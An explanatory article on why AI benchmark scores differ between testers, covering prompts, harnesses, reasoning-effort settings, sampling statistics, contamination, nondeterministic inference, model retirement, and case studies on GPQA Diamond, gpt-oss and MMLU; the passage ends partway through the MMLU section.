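# Reproducibility and construct validity of frontier AI benchmark scores

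## What a benchmark score is and what can go wrong with it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. An item may be an exam question, a puzzle or a software bug to fix. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark results with almost every new model, and customers, journalists and governments use those results to judge what the model can do. The results released with a new model are its launch evaluation. Each number the developer publishes is a reported score, and a number that another tester obtains is an independent score.

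A benchmark score can lack reproducibility, meaning that another tester who runs the same benchmark on the same model gets a different number. It can also lack construct validity, a term from psychology, meaning that it is a poor guide to the ability the benchmark is named after, even if every tester gets the same number.

### From a list of questions to a percentage

A developer might announce, "Our new model scores 85% on GPQA Diamond, showing expert-level scientific reasoning." GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Although it is about as simple as benchmarks get, a tester still has to make many decisions to produce a score.

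The tester first decides which version of the benchmark to use, whether to run all of it or a sample, and what to do about items that will not run. The tester then chooses the prompt, the text that wraps each question. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four public programs for testing models on GPQA Diamond and found that no two set it up in quite the same way. One program's prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, while another's requires only a letter. The programs' default temperatures, which control how much randomness goes into choosing each next word, range from 0 to 1.

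The harness is the software that sets a model's prompts, tools, memory and limits during a test. For GPQA Diamond, it does little more than send each question and collect the reply. When the items are tasks, such as repairing a program, the tester has to choose which tools the model gets, how much it retains from earlier steps and when it must stop. The tester also has to build the virtual computer the model works in and decide whether the model can access the web, where the answers may be available.

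Models also have their own settings, including reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide lists seven levels from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them, and a separate "pro" mode in which the model does more work at any chosen level. Leaving the setting alone does not give testers a common baseline, because the defaults differ. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists them: medium for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, high for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and max for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Choosing "high" for every model doesn't solve the problem either, because high is the top level on Google's Gemini 4 Argon but two levels below the top on GPT-6 Astra. Testers may also be unable to follow an older protocol exactly,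 because OpenAI's interface rejects any temperature setting for GPT-6 Astra.

A model's thinking also uses tokens, the words or fragments of words that models write in, and testers usually cap the number of tokens. OpenAI warns that a model can hit the cap before it produces any visible answer, and suggests starting with room for at least 25,000 tokens. When the cap is tight, some of the answers marked wrong are blank.

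Most testers reach a model over the internet, sometimes through a company other than its developer. Epoch AI found that some of these companies cut answers short or return errors, so testers have to decide whether a failed request counts as a wrong answer. When Epoch AI studied these companies, it counted a failed request as wrong after up to three retries. For the scores on its public site, it tries to clear the errors first.

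The tester must then extract a letter from each of the 198 replies, usually with a short search pattern that takes, for instance, whatever follows the word "Answer". If the model wrote "so it must be C" and the pattern doesn't match that wording, a correct answer scores zero. With the letters extracted, grading GPQA Diamond is trivial. Coding benchmarks grade by running the model's program against a set of tests, and some benchmarks with free-text answers use a second language model as the grader, which the tester must also choose.

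The model got 168 of 198 items right, or 84.8%, which the announcement rounds to 85% and presents with the claim about expert-level reasoning. There is no common rule for the choices behind this number. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards institute NIST opened for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

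### Several attempts at the same item

Even the arithmetic involves a choice, because a tester can ask the model each question more than once. The simplest approach is to average the scores of all the answers. Two other ways of counting give quite different numbers.

Pass@k is the share of items for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula that testers still use. Collect n attempts at an item, count the correct ones, c, and compute

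1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible picks of k attempts that contain no correct one. If a model gets an item right in three attempts out of ten, its pass@1 on that item is 30% and its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The benchmark score is the average over items.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. These scores use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that this amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best attempt, which a user rarely has. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the oracle chose from a hundred, but only 44.5% when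 the attempt with the highest average probability under the model was chosen instead. The 44.5% figure is more relevant to someone who wants one working program.

A consensus score is the share of items for which the most common of several sampled answers is correct. The idea goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 answers per question from Google's model PaLM and took the most common one, which raised its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. A user could do the same, because picking the most common answer doesn't require knowing the correct one. The method only works when a program can tell whether two answers match, as it can with numbers or letters.

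Voting can also lower a score. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a study of small models on hard science problems, shows that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to settle on that answer. For example, a model might answer each of two four-option questions correctly 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options on the first question but all fall on one option on the second, a large vote will get the first right and the second wrong. On this pair, the same model has an average score of 40%, a consensus score of 50% and a pass@10 above 99%.

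### How far chance can move a score

Suppose everybody agrees on the setup and each item gets one attempt. The 85% is still uncertain, since the 198 items stand in for all the similar questions that the benchmark's authors could have written. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation that comes from using a limited number of items or runs. For a score p on n items, each simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

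√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.85 and n = 198, the standard error is √(0.1275 / 198) ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so it runs from roughly 80% to 90%.

That margin is wide for a field in which companies advertise leads of a point or two. Suppose a rival model scores 90% on the same items, a five-point lead. If the two scores are treated as separate experiments, the margin of error on their difference is about 6.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. But both models answered the same questions, and models tend to get the same questions wrong, so Miller recommends comparing them item by item. If their item results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 4.6 points, which is smaller than the lead. This calculation requires the item-level results as well as the two published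 percentages.

Rerunning a model on the same 198 items involves less uncertainty than the formula implies, because only the randomness in the model's answers can change the score. The standard error for one such run is at most 2.5 points. Averaging several attempts per item reduces the uncertainty from this randomness, but not the uncertainty from the choice of items. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items. Four attempts per item then halve the total variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of attempts can remove the third of it that comes from the choice of items.

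Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce random variation in scores, though it may take less computation than other methods, because it can change the score itself. For example, suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to certainty across the questions on a true/false test. At the normal temperature, the model averages 67%. At zero, it always gives its likelier answer, and the average rises to 75%.

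The formula assumes that items are independent, which fails when many questions concern one passage of text. On the reading benchmark DROP, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this kind of formula for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and GPQA Diamond is close to that line. One of the paper's examples is a test with 20 items, on which the formula would give a model that got all of them right a standard error of zero. NIST has since tried statistical models that can also estimate how hard each item is. It used 22 language models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and reports that in many cases the statistical models estimate the uncertainty more precisely.

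### Reproducing and replicating

Reproducing a score means rerunning the stated setup and getting the same score within sampling error. Replicating a score means using one's own setup and getting the same score within sampling error. Not everyone uses the terms this way. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the computing society's definitions of the two, and the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) describes research communities that use them in opposite senses.

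Outsiders cannot reproduce a score if the developer has not disclosed the setup. They can only attempt a replication with a setup of their own, and a mismatch is hard to interpret because the developer may have picked a flattering setup or the outsiders may have used a poor prompt. A successful replication is stronger evidence than a reproduction because it shows that the score holds under a different prompt and harness, while a reproduction can repeat a bug in the original setup.

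Getting the same score on a rerun or in a different harness doesn't guarantee that the score measures what the benchmark claims to measure. A hypothetical benchmark called LegalReason has 200 four-option questions about contracts. Its question writers wrote the correct options carefully and rushed the wrong ones, and the correct option is the longest on 170 questions. A ten-line program that ignores the question and picks the longest option scores 85%. It gets the same score on every rerun and in any other harness that shows the options in full. If the options are trimmed to equal length, its score drops to about 25%, the rate for guessing.

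The National Academies use an archery target to illustrate the difference between precision and accuracy. Three arrows close together in the outer ring are precise but inaccurate. The Academies add that one can judge accuracy only against a known standard of truth. There is no such known standard for an ability such as legal reasoning.

### What the number measures

Psychologists worked on tests of traits that can't be observed directly long before language models existed. The ability or property a test is meant to measure is called the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years considering what to investigate before publishing a test. They had in mind traits such as anxiety,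 for which no single outside measurement is an adequate standard.

Their worked example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation could have other explanations, such as that the test measures academic ambition. More evidence is needed to choose between them. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation.

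*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, distinguishes between the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure, the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A critic can accept the metric and still doubt that grade-school problems represent mathematical reasoning.

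Coverage is the extent to which a benchmark's items sample the whole construct rather than only the part that is convenient to test. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

Other evidence comes from comparing measures. Scores on a test of scientific reasoning should rise and fall with scores on tests of the same ability that other people built by different methods, and should be less closely related to skills such as following formatting instructions. LegalReason would not pass this check, since the ten-line program would fail a bar exam with written answers. Evidence can also come from how well scores predict performance outside the test. If models with higher GPQA Diamond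 scores make fewer mistakes when working chemists use them, that supports the announcement's claim of expert-level reasoning in a way that rerunning the benchmark could not.

People can come to trust a test over time. According to Cronbach and Meehl, people first accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. It proved more regular than touch, physicists found a theory that explained why, and eventually people trusted the thermometer even when it disagreed with touch. Benchmarks of reasoning are at a much earlier stage, with no agreed theory of what they measure.

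In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. If a launch announcement reports 85% on GPQA Diamond, the score is solid support for "answers most GPQA Diamond questions correctly", weaker support for "is good at graduate-level science questions" and weaker still for "reasons like an expert". Messick named two main threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may be affected by things unrelated to the construct. These influences can lower scores, as when a model that knows the chemistry loses marks because of a strict answer format. They can also raise scores, and one of Messick's examples is test material that some test takers already know well, such as a sight-reading piece that a musician has memorized.

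Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on large amounts of web text, and items get in by several routes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists copies of the benchmark's files, discussions of its items in blog posts and teaching materials, later training on question-and-answer sets that resemble the benchmark, and deliberate inclusion by people seeking a higher leaderboard rank. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for finding exact matches in very large text collections, traced some GPQA items to papers and blogs that had quoted them as examples. Most of the contaminated items it found had the answer alongside the question.

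Contamination doesn't make a score less reproducible, because every tester evaluates a model trained on the same text. It is also hard to prevent. Copies of a new benchmark soon spread across websites and derived datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), and even benchmarks with restricted access can leak into training data indirectly. Developers can filter out exact copies of the items, but paraphrases and translations will get through.

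## Reported and independent scores compared: GPQA Diamond and gpt-oss-20b

Independent testers often get about the same score as the developer. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the reported score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, with the average from its own runs.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch AI's standard error (points) | p-value |
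|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
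| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

The p-values come from a z-test, which divides each gap by Epoch AI's standard error. For GPT-5, that gives 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55. If the two scores differed only by chance, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur 59% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest gap, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about a third of the time. None of the eight p-values is close to 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

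Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. It notes that developers could have raised their scores by reporting a majority vote over several answers, but says it found no evidence that they did this.

### Gaps the test would miss

A gap counts as significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. If a developer had raised its reported score three points by voting, the resulting gap would probably not have been significant in any row of the table.

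Epoch AI's standard error includes uncertainty from the choice of questions, but the developers used the same 198 questions, so a more sensitive test would count only the randomness in the model's answers. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which reduces that randomness to less than a percentage point. If a developer had also averaged 16 runs, a gap of about two and a half points would be unlikely to come from randomness alone. The comparison doesn't include the number of runs behind the developers' scores, so nobody can apply this test to the table.

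Six of the eight reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and across all eight, the reported scores average 0.7 points higher. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, six or more of the eight would fall on the same side about 29% of the time, so the split is not statistically significant under a sign test.

The Mistral row is unusual, though, because Mistral did not publish a GPQA result for this model, and Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Without that row, six of seven reported scores are higher than the independent ones, the mean gap rises to 1.1 points, and a t-test on the seven gaps gives a p-value of about 0.02. This suggests that developers' scores on this benchmark may run about a point high, but the evidence is weak because it comes from seven models and a calculation made after seeing the data.

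A one-point difference between the reported and independent scores could have an innocent cause, such as different grading rules. Epoch AI's grader gives no credit unless the reply contains the answer in the form "Answer: C". This rule is strict enough that one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A developer with a more forgiving grader would report a slightly higher score for the same answers.

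The comparison's bigger weakness is its coverage, since it has one benchmark and one model per developer. Epoch AI's site describes a case that would have looked quite different. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a margin of 3 points. The gap is more than three times that margin, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Epoch AI attributes it to differences in settings but can't say which ones, because testers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used. The table omits this gap because it uses Anthropic's stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1.

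Newer models seem less sensitive to such choices on multiple-choice questions. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model family from OpenAI, and got average scores on GPQA Diamond from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same. So the agreement in the table may be partly due to the test's simplicity. Matching a reported score is much harder when the model works through a task with tools.

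### Rebuilding the setup behind gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a tester can be sure of having the same model that OpenAI tested. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the smaller model, at high reasoning effort, solved 60.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. At medium effort on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, it scored 90.4% with tools and 72.1% without them.

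The model card says these are single-attempt scores. It also says OpenAI trained the models to use a web browser and a Python tool, but it doesn't say which tools the model had for the AIME questions. For the coding tests, it mentions a terminal tool resembling the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but doesn't describe the harness further.

Independent testers using their own setups got much lower scores than OpenAI reported. On the official SWE-bench leaderboard, gpt-oss-120b has 26%, against a reported 62.4%. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and got 69% for the smaller model and 64% for the larger. OpenAI reported 85.3% for the smaller and 90.0% for the larger at high effort, and 80.4% and 85.9% at low effort. Bi, Chen and colleagues treated the smaller model's lead as a surprising fact about the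 models. But the larger model scores higher at every effort level in OpenAI's results, so a fault in the outside setup is at least as likely an explanation. That fault can't be missing tools, since MMLU doesn't need any.

Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, found much of the explanation for the coding gap in the leaderboard's logs. While fixing bugs, gpt-oss-120b had called a file-editing tool named apply_patch 860 times, and every call failed because the leaderboard's harness had no such tool. Codex has a tool with that name, so the model hadn't made it up at random. When Mavrin added the tool to the harness, the failed calls stopped.

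If training had left the model with a tendency to call certain tools, it might call them even when the prompt offered none. To find the other tools, Mavrin therefore gave gpt-oss-20b 651 pieces of reasoning from old logs, with no tools defined, and recorded what it tried to call. The most common call was to a tool that runs commands, in 4.8% of cases, followed by one that lists a project's files, at 3.4%.

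Asking the model directly was less reliable. Its answers included more than 170 tools for browsing code, most of them probably made up. Mavrin therefore checked each name against the model's real calls. Mavrin kept the file-listing tool because it appeared in 28% of the model's descriptions and in 101 real calls, but dropped a file-writing tool that appeared in 7.5% of the descriptions and in no real calls. The final set had tools for running commands, listing files, searching, opening files and applying edits.

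The position of the tool descriptions in the prompt also mattered. OpenAI's public guide puts them in the developer message, but the model still didn't use the tools reliably when they were described there. When Mavrin moved the descriptions to the system message, which comes first, the model called the file-listing tool on 98.6% of prompts that asked it to explore a project. Without any tool descriptions, the figure was 29.4%.

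The other change was to the message format. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own format, Harmony, which puts the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer in separate channels. Most software for running models converts Harmony into a more common format, Chat Completions, and the conversion can lose or distort information. Mavrin wrote a harness that uses Harmony throughout and lets the model retry a malformed tool call up to ten times.

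With both changes in place, the scores matched:

| Benchmark and reasoning effort | OpenAI's reported score | Mavrin's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

Mavrin calls this the first independent reproduction of the scores. It is closer to a replication, because OpenAI had not disclosed the setup and Mavrin got the same result with a new harness. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported these scores honestly.

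In the high-effort coding runs, the model sometimes hit its length limit before finishing. Mavrin restarted those attempts until the model reached a final answer, which gave some tasks extra chances. OpenAI doesn't say how it handled such cases, so the two high-effort scores may not be strictly comparable. Mavrin describes no such restarts at medium effort, where the two scores match just as closely.

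The experiment is weaker evidence about why the leaderboard score was so low. Mavrin calls the 36-point gap for gpt-oss-120b "the expected cost of harness mismatch", but ran the new harness only on gpt-oss-20b, which has no leaderboard entry of its own. Mavrin also doesn't report a benchmark run with the right tools and the wrong format, or the reverse, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. There is some outside evidence that the format can matter this much. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own interface and Chat Completions.

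The two kinds of score could lead a buyer to opposite conclusions. At 60.7%, gpt-oss-20b looks like a strong coding model for an ordinary desktop computer. But a buyer who connects it to a standard coding tool may get a result closer to the lower leaderboard score, so that score is the more useful forecast for them.

### What published results leave out

Mavrin had to work out the setup from the model's behavior because the developer hadn't published it, which is normal. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models into one database and checked which settings accompanied each. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, which came from 19 organizations, 202 (95%) lacked the temperature, the token limit, or both. Across the whole database, the figure was 96.5%.

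For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the database held results from both the developer and someone else. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' entries included none.

These percentages could be too high or too low. Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, don't accept a temperature setting, so a tester has none to report. The database also draws on leaderboards and volunteers' contributions, so it may lack settings that a developer reported only in an appendix. But except on tasks that use tools, the check requires only the temperature and the token limit, so a result can pass without stating the reasoning effort.

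Differences in reasoning effort may explain much of the most striking disagreement that Reuel and colleagues found for GPT-5. Its scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. OpenAI sold GPT-5 under one name at every effort level, but when it came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that it beat every other model on the firm's combined index at high effort and was close to the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page lists 99.4% for GPT-5 at high effort, so even the 98.9% may come from a different setting. The 84.7% could come from minimal effort, a stricter grader or a tight token limit, and readers can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

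Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organization had scored the same model on the same measure. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. This figure measures something different from Epoch AI's table, which suggests far less disagreement. Many of the 94 cases may involve two outside testers and no developer, and the threshold ignores sampling error.

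Some of the apparent disagreements may come from comparing different models or benchmarks. The database uses software to match model and benchmark names across sources. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software was right about 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. In one disagreement, Llama 3.2 has a score of 20.9% from one organization and 61.8% from another on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organizations may well have tested different models.

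For most scores, there is nothing to compare. The database has a single source for 98.2% of its combinations of model and benchmark.

Later testers use the papers that introduce benchmarks as a guide, but these papers also have gaps in reporting. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable. They then checked twelve well-known benchmark papers. Eight introduce agent benchmarks, in which the model completes tasks in several steps, and four introduce older tests of fixed questions.

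Each paper received separate scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described the benchmark version, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the kinds of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older papers averaged 0.66, though the older papers weren't scored on the harness. On model settings alone, the agent papers averaged 0.56 and the older ones 0.50, and only two of the twelve papers earned full marks. Most gave a temperature or an equivalent, but they usually left out the token limit, the software that ran the model and the date of the run. None of the eight agent papers reported what its tests had cost to run or identified the software environment precisely enough for someone else to recover it.

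In this small pilot, one person scored the papers in a single pass, using only the abstract and the project's code page for two of them. The scoring was also generous in places. AgentBench, the best of the agent papers, got full marks for its settings although it didn't report the date or the software. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in any of the papers, only omissions.

### Different answers at temperature zero

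A rerun may not produce the same text even when every setting is published. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable next token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,234, rounds that to 1,230, and ends up with 1,230 again after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

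Thinking Machines repeated the same large calculation a thousand times on one graphics chip, and the results were identical to the last digit. Such a chip does thousands of calculations at once, and many engineers had assumed that the order varies because these finish in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines shows that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models.

The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides long sums differently for small and large batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a tester can neither see nor control. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two candidates are almost tied, and all the text after that point may then be different. In Thinking Machines' test, repeated answers to one prompt agreed for the first 102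 tokens and then diverged.

This acts like a little extra randomness in a benchmark score. It could change a few answers from right to wrong between two runs, and averaging several runs reduces the effect. It can't plausibly account for a ten-point gap like the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This slows it down. A post on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* mentions a job that went from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such a mode to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. People who run open-weight models themselves can switch it on, but someone testing a model over the internet depends on the company that hosts it.

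### Models that change or disappear

A company that hosts a model can change the model or the equipment it runs on without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cheap way to detect such changes. Some hosts return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the reply. The researchers sent the prompt "x", requested a single token and recorded those probabilities. Because the probabilities vary slightly between requests, the method compares averages from different times and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. At the prices the researchers used, checking a model every hour for a year costs about 14 cents, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a small part of MMLU.

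One study monitored 189 hosted models from ten companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, affecting 29 of the models. Most involved open-weight models hosted by companies other than the developer. The method can't distinguish a change to the model from a change to the chips or software, and it doesn't show whether any benchmark score changed. It also works only where the host returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, 23% of the services did so, and the rest could be more or less stable.

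Stating the exact version of a model doesn't remove the problem. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a host can change how it runs a model while keeping the same dated name, and that most existing checks instead look for one model being swapped for another. Hosts can also mishandle a request. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss through Amazon's hosting service by way of OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, and it performed the same at low, medium and high.

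Eventually the developer withdraws the model, and nobody outside the company can rerun it. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model, including the 3.5 and 3.7 versions, between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o1 and several others to shut down on a single day in October 2026.

In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34.3% of those papers relied on at least one model that its developer had shut down. In 1,348 of them, every closed model used had been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so even when a model with the same name is still available, readers often can't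 tell whether it is the one the researchers used.

Biomedical research has the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) covers 8,931 uses of a named model in biomedical papers. In 42% of those uses, the model had been retired before the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years.

Sometimes a model remains available for only weeks after it is tested. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the fifteen models it originally named were no longer available. Four of the eight in its main table were unavailable about a month after they were measured.

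Mavrin could check OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-20b months after its release because the weights were still available to download. No outsider can do the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the ten-point gap between Anthropic's score and Epoch AI's will probably stay unexplained unless Anthropic publishes its original settings and logs.

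## MMLU: how prompts, answer extraction and repeated attempts change a score

Researchers understand a 15-point gap in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) scores from 2023 better than the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because they could run both the model and the competing test programs themselves. MMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

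For several years, developers gave MMLU more prominence than almost any other test. Virtually every evaluation of a language model included it, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). It no longer separates the best models. Models had reached the human baseline by 2024, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, and in 2025 OpenAI reported 90.0% even for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

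The old disputes over MMLU are still useful because the test is simple. Each question has one correct letter, and there are enough questions to keep the standard error below half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of several points between two testers' scores for the same model.

### Three ways to mark one question

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. For *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face ran eight open models through three public programs for MMLU. The first came from the Berkeley team that created the test, and Meta had adapted it for its paper. The second came from Stanford, and the third, which the leaderboard used, came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

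All three programs show the model five worked examples before each question, and their prompts are nearly the same. Stanford's and EleutherAI's put "Question:" before the question. Only EleutherAI's puts "Choices:" before the options and leaves out an opening line that names the subject. The programs differ more in how they work out which option the model chose.

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. Option A, the correct one, is that transporter proteins called GLUT4 carry it in. Option B is that it gets in only when insulin is present, and options C and D name other proteins.

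A language model responds to a prompt by giving every possible next token a probability. Suppose that after the word "Answer:" a model gives 30% to "The", 20% to "A", 10% to "B" and less to "C" and "D". These numbers are invented, but they are enough to produce three different results:

- Berkeley's program compares only the four letters. "A" has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the point.
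- Stanford's program takes the likeliest token of all. That is "The", which isn't an option, so the model gets nothing.
- EleutherAI's program, in the version from January 2023, compares the full text of each answer, including its letter. It multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the text. If the model would follow "A" with the exact words about GLUT4 20% of the time, option A gets 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. If it would follow "B" with the words about insulin 60% of the time, option B gets 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. The program picks B, and the model gets nothing.

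Multiplying probabilities puts long answers and unusual words at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the result by another number below one. Testers can also choose whether to offset this by averaging over the number of tokens.

Hugging Face's results for six of the eight models show how much the choice of program mattered:

| Model | Berkeley's program (%) | Stanford's program (%) | EleutherAI's program (%) |
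|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Berkeley's and Stanford's programs give nearly the same scores, so the models can't have lost many points by starting their answers with a word like "The". They had probably learned from the five worked examples to reply with a letter. EleutherAI's program lowered LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points and Falcon-40B's by only three to four, which put Falcon-40B in first place. Falcon-40B trailed LLaMA 65B by more than six points under both of the other programs.

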